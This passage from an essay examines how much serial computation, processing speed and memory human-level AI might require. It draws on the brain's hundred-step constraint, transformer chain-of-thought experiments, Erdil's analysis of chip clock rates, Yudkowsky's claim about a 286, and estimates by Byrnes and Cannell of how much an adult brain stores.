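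The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that fast computers don't remove this difficulty. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at the 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron that the work of Beniaguev and colleagues implies, simulating all 302 would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what one RTX 4090 can do. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its nervous system's behaviour.

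## How many steps must happen one after another

Estimates of the brain's computing speed measure throughput, the amount of computation it does per second. They don't show how much of that computation has to wait for earlier steps to finish.

Some writers on AI suggest that general intelligence needs very little serial computation. If they are right, a machine with a slow clock could think as well as a person, provided it had enough units working in parallel. It would also matter little that clock rates have grown much less than throughput since the 286.

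### The hundred-step constraint

The main evidence for the suggestion is that neurons are slow. The psychologist David Rumelhart points out in *The Architecture of Mind* that neurons work in milliseconds and computer components in nanoseconds, a million times faster. Yet people can recognise an object, retrieve a memory or understand a sentence in about a second. A neuron can fire only about a hundred times in that second, so the brain can't be relying on much more than a hundred steps one after another.

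Rumelhart calls this the "100-step program" constraint, a name he takes from the computer scientist Jerome Feldman. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) credits the rule to a 1982 paper by Feldman and Dana Ballard.

The number is approximate. Ron Mallon, in lecture notes on the argument, says a neuron can change state 100 to 1,000 times per second, which gives 100 to 1,000 steps. Even 1,000 steps is very few for a computer, since a 1 GHz processor ticks 1,000 times in a millionth of a second.

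Rumelhart used the constraint to argue for connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units. He reasoned that the brain must make up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once. One could build a serial computer from neuron-like units, but it would be too slow for all but the simplest things people do in a second.

Mallon objects that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Clicking "print" is one step for the person but many for the computer, which has to print every letter. Similarly, a neuron may do several steps' worth of work each time it fires. The artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cell had seven layers, and each layer has to wait for the one below it. If every neuron in the chain were that complicated, a hundred neural steps would correspond to about 700 steps in an artificial network, which loosens the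 constraint but is still a small number.

Mallon also objects to how connectionists used the argument. The constraint limits how many steps can happen one after another in any kind of program. Programs that manipulate symbols according to rules can also do many things at once, so the constraint doesn't count against them in particular.

### Thinking for longer than a second

Human thought is limited to about a hundred sequential steps a second, so people who think for longer can take more steps. Recognising a face takes a second, but proving a theorem can take months. An hour of thought allows about 360,000 steps, and a working year of 2,000 hours allows about 7 × 10⁸.

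It is unclear how much of a long thought is a single chain of steps. In an early paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky wrote that human thought may be massively parallel at the lower levels but that its overall flow is still serial. A reader disagreed in a mailing-list reply, *RE: PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. The reader thought the brain was quite parallel at all levels, with only a few bottlenecks that force steps into sequence, such as having to speak one word at a time. If so, the chain is shorter than the hours spent thinking would suggest.

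But even 7 × 10⁸ steps is not many for a computer, since a 2.5 GHz processor completes that many clock cycles in about 0.3 seconds. A year of thought takes a year because neurons are slow, and the chain of steps in it is at most moderately long. So this objection doesn't refute the suggestion, as long as "little serial computation" means little by the standards of ordinary processors.

Yudkowsky uses "serial causal depth" to mean the number of events that follow one another in a process. If people had talked without a break for the last 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² remarks in a row. A processor from 2013 can carry out about 10¹⁴ dependent events in a day. He was struck by how poorly people use this depth.

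Yudkowsky accepts that the brain manages with few serial steps, but regards this as a weakness that machines need not share. He lists running long, error-free chains of reasoning among the useful abilities that humans lack. His argument is about what a machine could gain beyond human ability, so it doesn't conflict with the suggestion that human-level intelligence needs few serial steps.

### Few steps but many operations

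The constraint limits how many steps can happen one after another, but not how much can happen at each step. In Yudkowsky's example, the visual cortex has billions of neurons, so recognising something could easily involve billions of operations, but not a billion that must happen one after another.

If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second in 100 steps, it does 10¹³ operations at each step. An RTX 4090 running at its peak speed would need about 0.12 seconds for one step, so it would run at about a twelfth of human speed. A 286 doing a million additions a second would need 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, for the same step. Needing few serial steps helps graphics chips but not a small serial computer, which would need a very different program that does far fewer operations in total.

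Serial and parallel machines are not interchangeable, but a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by updating each unit in turn and applying the new values only after computing them all. Rumelhart and other connectionists simulated their networks on ordinary computers this way. If the network has a million units, the computer does a million updates for each network step, which takes longer but gives the same result.

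Extra processing units can't shorten a chain of dependent steps. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting limit on speedup. If 1% of a program's running time is spent on work that must be serial, adding processors can never make the program more than a hundred times faster, even if the other 99% takes no time.

The brain shows that a hundred steps a second is enough, but because of this asymmetry, it doesn't show that working at that speed takes the fewest operations. Suppose some method could recognise objects with far fewer operations overall, but needed thousands of steps one after another. Evolution could not have used it, because an animal with slow neurons would have taken too long to recognise anything.

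Calculating the sine of an angle shows how such a trade can work. If a program must return the answer within two clock ticks, the programmer has little choice but to store a huge table of answers in advance. With ten ticks, the program can first reduce the angle to a standard range and then use a much smaller table. With a couple of hundred, it can use a short formula and no table. If the brain relies heavily on the equivalent of big tables, its total computation could be well above the minimum needed.

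The savings could be small, because moving data between memory and processor takes energy and time, and a fast serial processor has to fetch almost everything from elsewhere. The brain stores its knowledge in the same synapses that do the computing, so a method that looks wasteful if we count only operations may be quite efficient if we also count data movement. Graphics chips have many times more arithmetic units than ordinary processors of similar size, which suggests that engineers also find parallel speed much easier to achieve than serial speed. But nobody has searched very hard for serial methods of seeing or planning, so we shouldn't assume that none exist.

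### Problems that cannot be split up

Some problems seem to require a long chain of steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so the solver has to work through a long series of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take the same total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

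A large team can add up a million numbers in 20 rounds, rather than one number at a time, by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Doubling the count adds only one round. Liu and colleagues call problems like this parallel. They require that a network can solve the problem with a number of layers that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, and a number of units that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size itself. They call every other problem inherently serial.

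One example is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. Mathematicians have proved that this system can carry out any computation, so predicting a cell many rows down seems to require working out the rows in order. Idealised billiard balls can also carry out any computation, so predicting exactly where many colliding objects will end up also seems to require working through the collisions in order.

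All of this depends on the assumption that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps have no efficient parallel solution. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

The theory applies directly to language models. Most are transformers, which produce each token (a word or piece of a word) by passing their input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Liu and colleagues cite proofs by William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others that such a network, with numbers of limited precision, can solve only problems for which some fixed number of steps is enough at every size. Given the usual assumptions, it must fail on large enough cases of an inherently serial problem. A shallow network can sometimes compensate by being wider, but the width it needs may grow exponentially. If each extra item in the problem doubled the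 number of units, a problem with 100 items would need about 10³⁰ units.

A transformer can escape this limit by writing down intermediate results, usually called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so every new token gives it another pass through all the layers. Liu and colleagues cite proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Li and colleagues (2024) that this lets a transformer solve problems it otherwise could not.

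Taking many steps is not always enough. Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, start from random noise and refine it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the refining network has a fixed number of layers, the whole model remains as limited as that network, even with infinitely many rounds.

This rules out the most extreme version of the suggestion that intelligence needs few serial steps, which is that a wide enough machine could answer any question in a hundred steps. But people can't answer every question in so few steps either. Nobody can look at a row of Rule 110 and see what the thousandth row will be. A person would work through the rows one by one with a pencil, much as a transformer writes out intermediate steps.

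The results also concern the worst case, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A problem can be inherently serial in general even if most cases in practice have a shortcut. An approximate answer may also be enough. A tennis player doesn't calculate the ball's flight exactly, and a chess player doesn't examine every line to the end. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial. That seems plausible for long proofs, but we can't tell from the theory what share of a scientist's or an engineer's work is like that.

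A mostly parallel machine could also send its serial work to a small conventional processor, as people already do when they run a simulation on a laptop. The intelligence that decides what to simulate could still need only a few serial steps.

### Longer reasoning against more attempts

Experimenters can use language models to test how far parallel work can replace a longer chain of steps. They can compare one long chain of thought with majority voting, which means asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. The attempts don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once. For a fair comparison, both methods get the same total number of tokens.

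Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed a puzzle for *Let Me Think!* in which a long chain of reasoning should have the greatest advantage. The model gets a list of connections between numbered points, in random order. The connections form two separate networks, and the model must say which of two target points is in the same network as the starting point.

In the simplest version, each network is a single path. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that the model can explore only by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. If the paths have length 100, a model can always find the answer with 99 lookups, but with 49 or fewer it is right exactly half the time. That is no better than chance, and taking a vote among a thousand such attempts doesn't improve it.

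Their harder version is a series of junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other, and the model can't tell in advance which is shorter. With 200 junctions and short routes of length 5, the shortest way through is about 1,000 steps, but a model that guesses at each junction will take about 1,500 on average. By the formulas of Mirtaheri and colleagues, a model with 2,400 queries can succeed at least 98% of the time, while a model with 1,200 does at most a quarter of a percentage point better than chance. If the shorter attempts make independent errors, voting among them would take at least 7,500 attempts to be right even two times in three, which is nearly 4,000 times as many queries as the single long attempt.

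They then tested puzzles of this type on a small transformer they trained from scratch and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available reasoning model. With both, over some range of lengths, shortening the chain of thought slightly meant the model needed many more attempts to make up for it. When they trained models on the puzzle by rewarding correct answers, the chains gradually grew longer.

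This is strong evidence that the effect exists, but the puzzle was built to produce it. Results on more ordinary tasks point both ways.

*L1* (2025) compares the two methods on small models that reason for a length set in advance. At the same token budget, majority voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning, though voting still improved accuracy by more than 10% in some cases. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar test with Gemma3, a family of models from Google, on tasks that take many turns. At each turn, the experimenters sampled enough short answers to use as many tokens as one chain of thought. Voting among these answers helped slightly, but the model was still less reliable than a larger one that also answered without reasoning, and it did much worse than when it reasoned at length. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that, in tests on three families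 of openly available models, having a model refine its earlier answers also beat voting at equal computation.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel lines of reasoning were about 22% more accurate than a single line extended by telling the model to wait and think more, and about 47% more accurate than a single line forced to an exact length. Extending one line of reasoning sometimes made the answers worse. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that picking the best of many answers written without prior reasoning can beat one answer written after full reasoning, with a much shorter wait.

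Part of the disagreement comes from how the experimenters lengthened the chain. *Does Thinking More always Help?* pushed models to continue after they would normally have stopped. A model that has already settled on an answer may have nothing useful to add, whereas a fresh attempt might find the right approach. The task also matters. In Gemma3's multi-turn tasks, an early mistake affects every later step, and in the junction puzzle, a chain that is too short never reaches the answer. A mathematics contest problem may instead depend on one good idea, which any of twenty attempts might find.

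Mirtaheri and colleagues note that the computation needed to run a transformer grows with the square of the length of its text, so long chains take more computation per token than short ones. Comparisons at equal numbers of tokens are therefore somewhat biased toward long chains.

These experiments show that there is often a minimum number of serial steps below which extra parallel work is nearly worthless, and that this minimum depends on the task. They don't show that intelligence needs a long chain of steps by the standards of ordinary processors. Even the short attempts contain many serial steps, because the model passes through all of its layers for every token.

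Yudkowsky makes a similar point about groups of people. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have. Kasparov still won after 62 moves, although his opponents had perhaps 5,000 times as many synapses as he did. But most of the voters were weak players, and Kasparov could read the team's online discussions, which makes the comparison less impressive.

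Yudkowsky also thinks that science benefits much more from another decade than from more scientists, because discoveries build on earlier ones. This is his impression as an outsider to most of the fields concerned. He suspects that much of the problem comes from how people organise research, and that a single AI spread over more hardware might not have it. The parts of such an AI could copy their full state to each other, whereas scientists can share what they know only by talking and writing.

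### Clock rate and speed of thought

In January 2024 Ege Erdil argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a chip does almost nothing useful in a single tick. If he is right, a processor ticking a billion times a second could not think ten million times as fast as the brain, even if the brain needs only a hundred steps a second.

Erdil's example was the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest store of data takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Running a language model consists mainly of matrix multiplications, each of which combines a list or table of numbers with a large table of stored weights. Any matrix multiplication takes the A100 at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,000 ticks. The chip gets close to its advertised speed only on multiplications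 large enough to take about 100 microseconds each, or 140,000 ticks.

A typical large model of the time had about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to happen one after another. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model could write about 50 tokens a second, which Erdil considered not far from human reading speed. The chip could serve many users in those 20 milliseconds, but it could not give any of them the next token sooner.

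The figure of 50 tokens a second describes the hardware and models of early 2024. It is not a hard limit, because it assumes that the operator wants to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. Most of the chip's arithmetic capacity would then go unused, and the operator would have to divide a large model among many chips to make each multiplication small enough. Commercial services now often exceed 50 tokens a second. Chip designers can also reduce the delays directly. Liu and colleagues give the example of Cerebras's CS-3, a computer built around a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. It keeps data on the chip and can fetch it at extremely high bandwidth.

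Erdil's count of 200 steps per token allows a rough comparison with the brain. A language model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers does 2 million multiplications in sequence, which takes 200 seconds at 50 tokens a second. A brain doing 100 steps a second would need 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, for the same number of steps.

A step in the model differs from a step in the brain, though. A matrix multiplication applies one fixed table of weights to its input, while all the neurons of the brain can respond to each other at once. The model's long chain of steps also has to pass through the words it writes, since each new token starts again at the first layer. Many of those tokens serve only to make a sentence grammatical, and a brain doesn't have to turn every intermediate thought into a word. The figure of 200 also depends on the model's design. Erdil assumed that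 two parts of each layer run in parallel, and without this there would be about twice as many steps.

Counting steps per word gives a rough check on the comparison. Erdil guesses that a person typing quickly writes about one word a second, which gives the brain some 100 steps per word. He counts 50 tokens as roughly 20 words, so a model that takes 200 steps per token takes about 500 per word. The two numbers are closer than one might expect for such different machines, but this could easily be a coincidence.

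Erdil concluded that it makes more sense to compare throughput than clock rates, and that AI systems did not yet think faster than people in any meaningful way. Some commenters replied that 50 tokens a second is already much faster than anybody can write. Erdil answered that this is only about 20 times faster than people, whereas computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster. He added that models get slower as they get better. Removing layers from a language model makes it faster but makes its answers worse, so tokens per second is a poor measure of how fast it thinks.

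Other people defend a more careful comparison of clock rates. They allow 1,000 clock cycles for the work of one neural spike. A 1 GHz processor could then do this work a million times a second, which is 10,000 times as often as a fast neuron fires. Critics object that this ignores how much the brain computes in parallel. The defenders reply that parallel work determines how much hardware a machine needs, and that only the serial work limits its speed.

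One critic who argued that a chip has no such advantage overestimated the arithmetic by a factor of 7,000. He treated 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, as a 7,000-by-7,000 table of numbers, and calculated that an H100 would need about a millisecond, or about a million ticks, to multiply two such tables for one round of spikes. But updating the neurons once only requires multiplying the table by a list of 7,000 numbers. Even if the update did take a millisecond, that would be a tenth of the interval between a fast neuron's spikes.

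The defenders seem right that running 10,000 times faster than the brain is physically possible, and the critics seem right that one chip can't do it. If each of the brain's steps involves 10¹³ operations, an H100 at its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 10 milliseconds per step, which only matches the brain's speed. Going 10,000 times faster would take at least 10,000 of these chips, and they would have to exchange results within a microsecond at every step.

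A commenter on Erdil's essay who works on AI chips described a machine that could do it. Every connection in the network would have its own multiplier, instead of sharing one with hundreds of thousands of others. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. The commenter estimated that the machine could run one or two million times as fast as a brain.

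Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit a machine with so much silicon. If a brain-sized network needed 10¹⁵ multipliers on a single chip, the chip would be more than a kilometre across. A signal could cross it only about 300,000 times a second, or 300 times the brain's rate if the brain runs at 1,000 steps a second. The commenter answered that engineers would use thousands of smaller chips joined by optical links, with each group of chips working on one layer. Erdil pointed out that the signals would still need time to travel, so the delay for each token would be similar. The commenter did not expect anybody to build such a machine, because slower systems that share their multipliers earn far more from the same silicon and electricity.

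## How small a computer might be enough

Some people have guessed that an ordinary computer from decades ago would be fast enough to think like a person if someone knew how to program it. These guesses are far below most estimates based on the brain, and the people who made them gave few arguments for them. Parts of the guesses can still be checked against what the old computers could do.

### Turing, McCarthy and Yudkowsky

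Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed a game to test machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. Turing thought computers were probably already fast enough to play this game well. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought this left a good margin for inefficiency.

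That comparison covers only serial speed. Billions of neurons work at the same time, whereas a computer of 1950 carried out one instruction at a time, at most some thousands a second. If general intelligence needs anything near the brain's 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, Turing's machines were about ten billion times too slow.

Turing was more concerned about memory than speed. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favoured the low end. He thought people use most of it to remember what they have seen, and he would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ bits (125 MB), at least against a blind opponent. His target was also modest. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with that much storage would leave an average interrogator with no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

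John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, was just as optimistic about speed. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he said he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He didn't say which computers he meant, and those of 1977 ranged from the first home computers to the Cray-1, a supercomputer that could do about 160 million FLOP/s and had 8 MB of memory.

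McCarthy argued that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people at a task, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. This is a reason to expect programs to need less computation as understanding improves, but we can't use it to estimate how much less. It would hold even if the best possible program needed a modern graphics card.

Yudkowsky made his two claims in late 2021, in an online conversation with Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI governance, about whether governments could control AI by controlling chips. Ngo asked how much more people could get out of existing hardware by improving only the programs, and mentioned an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold improvement over seven years. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence at human speed out of a 286, though perhaps with less fine motor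 control.

Ngo explained that he meant what human researchers could do in a decade or so. Yudkowsky then said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity levelled off at needing only a home computer from 1995. He didn't know whether getting fairly close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

Neither claim forecasts what the first general AI will need. When the conversation returned to policy, Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers might keep a limited kind of AI locked up for seven years if they controlled all the chips for training neural networks. He worried about a new method as important as deep learning, which would require them to control individual graphics cards.

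He gave no argument specific to the 286. He said that switching to a different method often gains far more than making a fixed method more efficient. He also thought that anybody who knew how the first general AI would work would stop using the brain to estimate how much computing it needs, just as nobody would estimate a computer's electricity use from a person's. He had specific ideas about how to build such a system but would not describe them, because publishing a correct idea could be dangerous. That may be a good reason, but it means other people cannot check his ideas.

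The closest he comes to an argument is his view that serial steps are worth more than parallel ones. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes him as saying that a skilled builder who can use a billion sequential operations per second needs fewer operations in total than one limited to a hundred. This may well be true for some tasks, but the 286 is a poor example because it can run only one or two million per second. At that rate, each operation would have to do the work of 50 to 100 million synaptic events. For the 1995 computer, at its peak speed, the figure is about a million.

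Savings that large are not absurd, since estimating a V100 chip's speed from its transistors gives a figure 200,000 times too high. But for the 286 claim to be true, the saving would have to be at least 250 times larger than that.

The trend Ngo mentioned makes the 1995 claim look less extreme. If a program ran on one RTX 4090 and the computing speed it needed then fell 44-fold every seven years, after about 25 years it would need only the speed of a 1995 home computer. Yudkowsky's figure of a hundred to a thousand years is longer. However, the 44-fold figure is for training programs to recognise images, and seven years of progress on one task is weak evidence about progress over another 25.

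### Catching a ball with a 286

One critic of the 286 claim tried to refute it with the simple task of catching a ball thrown from ten to fifteen feet away. The critic generously assumed that the computer needs only three greyscale pictures to work out the ball's path, and that each is 320 by 240 pixels, or 76,800 pixels. To find the ball, the program combines each pixel with its eight neighbours, which takes nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel.

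The fastest 286 ran at 12.5 MHz, so one tick lasted 80 nanoseconds. A multiplication took 13 ticks and an addition took 7. Each pixel takes 9 × (13 + 7) = 180 ticks, or 14.4 microseconds, and a whole image takes about 1.1 seconds. Three images take 3.3 seconds, and the ball lands before they are finished. A real program would be slower, because this estimate ignores the time the chip spends moving numbers in and out of the few slots where it does arithmetic.

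An engineer who had written vision programs without neural networks replied that nobody would do it this way on a slow machine. Engineers were already getting computers to sort tomatoes by sight in 1985. The program can start with one pixel from each four-by-four block. That leaves 4,800 pixels, which take about 0.07 seconds to process even with the same eighteen operations on each. If something looks interesting, the program can then process the pixels it skipped.

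Once it has found the ball, it only has to search near the last position. Searching a window of 20 by 20 pixels would take less than 6 milliseconds. The engineer once used this trick on a program that could handle only 8 images a second with the processor fully busy. With the trick, the program handled 30 a second using 5% of the processor, which is one seventy-fifth of the work per image. Human vision also reduces the work this way, since it is sharp only in a circle about one degree wide and the eyes have to move to look at anything else.

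The critic correctly calculated how long one method would take, but the engineer had a better one. To prove that no program could catch the ball, the critic would have had to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions a similar objection to the 286, that live video requires at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. Byrnes finds this plausible, but the engineer's reply also counters it.

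None of this makes it likely that a 286 could think. At 0.07 seconds per image, the chip could process about 14 images a second if it did nothing else, whereas a person can walk, talk and catch a ball at the same time.

### Memory in small machines

Lower bounds based on memory depend less on the method, because a program can't use knowledge it can't store. It may be able to recompute some things when it needs them, but that takes time.

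A 286 can address 16 MB, or about 1.3 × 10⁸ bits, roughly an eighth of what Turing thought typed conversation might need. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of stored knowledge to be enough, and that a 286 is too slow to make up for the shortage by recomputing things. He calls this a hunch, but it seems a better objection than the one about pixels, because looking at the world more cleverly doesn't reduce the number of facts a person knows.

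*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* uses vocabulary to look for a computer too small to be dangerous. A Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 KB of memory, can't hold even a list of 10,000 common English words, which takes about 76 KB. Language programs also need a record of what each word means. A common method gives each word a list of at least a hundred numbers. At one byte per number, 512 KB holds only about 5,000 words.

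A typical adult vocabulary of 20,000 words would take 2 MB in this form. A fully equipped 286 has 16 MB of memory, so vocabulary alone doesn't rule it out, but everything else a person knows would have to fit in the remaining 14 MB.

The same essay rates the Cray-1 as probably safe, partly because programmers have had that much computing power for decades without producing a general AI. This would not have persuaded McCarthy, who thought programmers lacked understanding, not computing power. Decades of failure show that a general AI program for such a machine is hard to find, but they are much weaker evidence that none exists.

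A typical home computer in 1995 had no more memory than a 286 can address, but its hard disk could hold several hundred megabytes, which is more than Turing's figure. Disks then took about ten milliseconds to find an item, so the computer could have looked up about a hundred items a second. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much of its knowledge a mind has to consult at each moment.

### How much an adult brain stores

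The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If a machine had to store one byte for each, it would need 100 terabytes of memory, about four thousand times what an RTX 4090 has. In January 2023 Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores 10 gigabytes or less.

He started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its 175 billion weights take up 700 GB in standard form, and he guessed that they could be compressed to 100 GB without much loss. He also guessed that GPT-3 holds a hundred times as much information about things such as grammar, celebrities and insects as any one person does. By these guesses, a person holds 1 GB of it. He thinks at least a tenth or so of the cortex mainly stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex would store about 10 GB.

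As a check, he calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about 10 GB. He thought this rate was, if anything, too high. He also doubted that skills such as seeing, hearing and moving take up much more room than facts, because programs that recognise speech or control robots already work fairly well, and he believes each would fit into less than a gigabyte.

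Most of these inputs are guesses, as Byrnes says. One commenter pointed out that the comparison with GPT-3 assumes a 2022 language model already holds everything needed for human-level language, which is much of what Byrnes is trying to find out. Byrnes thinks people beat such models mainly at working out how to do unfamiliar things, and that this advantage comes more from how people learn than from how much they have stored.

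In June 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate to 100 GB or less, after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised 9,000 or more books almost word for word. At a megabyte per book, that is 9 GB. Byrnes reckoned that this much ordinary English might compress to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress. It is also unclear whether Peek stored only the words or pictures of the pages.

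Peek's memory is good evidence of how much a brain can hold, but weaker evidence of how much memory intelligence requires, since most scientists and engineers can't recite even one book. The lower figure could still be right for a machine that only needs to match an ordinary expert.

Even at 100 GB, each synapse would hold less than a hundredth of a bit on average. Byrnes gives several reasons why the average could be this low. For example, the part of the cortex that first processes sight has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a small area of the view. Each patch probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. This duplication can't explain most of the gap, because that region is only about 18% of the cortex.

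A synapse does calculations as well as storing information. A computer can keep a fact in one place and fetch it whenever a calculation needs it, but the brain can't, so it may take a thousand synapses to supply the same fact to a thousand calculations. Several neighbouring synapses might also have to act together to make one working connection, and spare copies protect against neurons that misfire or die.

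In his 2024 update, Byrnes added that he had confused a memory's capacity with the amount of useful information in it. A language model whose 10¹¹ weights were set at random and then trained on a single word would have enormous capacity but almost no knowledge. He now thinks spare capacity helps learning. The brain may keep track of a vast number of unlikely ideas about the world in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would explain why AI developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

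This matters because Byrnes believes a real general intelligence would have to keep learning while it works. A compressed copy might retain all the knowledge of the larger original but have no room to learn more. He expects this to be manageable because he guesses that fewer than 1% of synaptic events involve updating those unlikely ideas. The rest could use a much smaller store designed for quick reading.

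### Reading the memory fast enough

The RTX 4090 graphics card reads about 1,000 GB per second from its memory. If all of a mind's knowledge takes up 10 GB, the card can read all of it 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for human-speed thought, though he admits he can't show it.

He also doubts that a mind has to read everything it knows at each step. He imagines Alice showing Bob a painting and asking whether it reminds him of anything. It doesn't, until she mentions a drawing she made of him at school, and then he sees the likeness at once. If Bob's brain had compared the painting with everything he knew, he would have remembered the drawing without help. So most memories seem to be dormant until another thought prompts them. A machine that worked this way would need much less bandwidth and could keep part of its knowledge in slower storage.

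The results in the table depend heavily on the size of the store. The 10 TB estimate comes from Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neural networks and graphics chips. The last row comes from a computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's essay and assumed 68 billion neurons with a thousand connections each. The last column assumes a read speed of 1,000 GB per second.

| Estimate of the store | Size | RTX 4090 cards needed to hold it | Time for one card to read that much |
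| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing, for typed conversation | 125 MB | 1 | about 0.0001 seconds |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 1 | 0.01 seconds |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 GB | 5 | 0.1 seconds |
| Cannell | 10 TB | 417 | 10 seconds |
| One byte per connection | 68 TB | 2,834 | 68 seconds |

Byrnes says that moving from 10 GB to 100 GB makes little difference to his conclusions, because he had already allowed for errors of that size. But 100 GB would not fit on an RTX 4090, which has only 24 GB of memory. The other 76 GB would have to stay in the PC's main memory, and fetching it would take more than two seconds, because the link to the card carries about 32 GB per second. The computer could then think at human speed only if Byrnes is right that most memories are dormant, or if a machine can manage with less knowledge than Peek had.

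Storing the engineer's 68 TB would take far more chips than doing the arithmetic. He calculated that 17 H100 chips running at their advertised peak could update every connection a thousand times a second. Holding the connections in memory would take 850 of them, at 80 GB each. When asked why a better design would need so much memory, he conceded that it probably wouldn't, but he still thought one RTX 4090 would be too small.

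### Cannell's objections

Cannell, the commenter who put the requirement at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, argued that graphics chips would spend most of their work multiplying zeros. He says that even in a small patch of cortex, at least nine in ten of the possible connections are missing. If the missing ones are stored as zeros, the tables have 10¹⁵ entries, and going through them 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he gives a lower equivalent of perhaps 10¹⁶, so even his own estimates leave the extra computation for sparse wiring uncertain.

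He thinks bandwidth is a problem even without the zeros. Graphics chips come near their peak speed by fetching a number once and using it many times, for example to handle requests from many users together. A single mind would use most of its connections only once before needing others. If each synaptic event requires fetching one byte, the brain's 10¹⁴ events a second would take the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

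This calculation assumes the program has a separate number for every synapse. If Byrnes is right that the brain stores the same things many times over, a program could fetch one number and use it in many places. The bandwidth objection therefore depends on whether the brain's knowledge can be compressed without making it slower to use.

Cannell argues that storage that is efficient to compute with is never also the most compact. His example is a program that stores a three-dimensional scene. The program can train a small neural network to reproduce the scene. The network takes up very little memory, but the computer has to run all of it to find out what is at a single point. The program can instead store the scene in a large, mostly empty index, which takes up far more memory but needs only a few steps to look up a point. He thinks the brain uses something like the large index and language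 models use something like the small network.

Byrnes replied that if this were the reason for the brain's many synapses, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than a language model does. He tried to compare them. GPT-3 takes perhaps 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token and learn from it. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it does ten times as much in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. So GPT-3 seemed to him to get about ten times more thinking out of each operation than the brain.

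Cannell put GPT-3's figure at about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP and the brain's between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹², which makes them about equal given the uncertainty. He seems closer to the truth about GPT-3, because Byrnes's figure is about right for processing a token but leaves out most of the work of learning from it. The comparison also treats one token as one thought, which is only a rough guess. It is at best weak evidence against the idea that the brain's way of storing things saves a very large amount of computation. Cannell added that the brain learns language from at most a hundredth as much text as GPT-3, so its extra synapses may help it learn even if they don't reduce the computation it needs to run.

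His other objection is that video game programmers got most of what they could out of each new generation of machines within a few years. He thinks no engineer will ever get a modern game engine to run on a graphics card from 2000, let alone on a 1970s Atari console. If AI is similar, people won't find that a 286 or a 1995 PC could have been intelligent all along.

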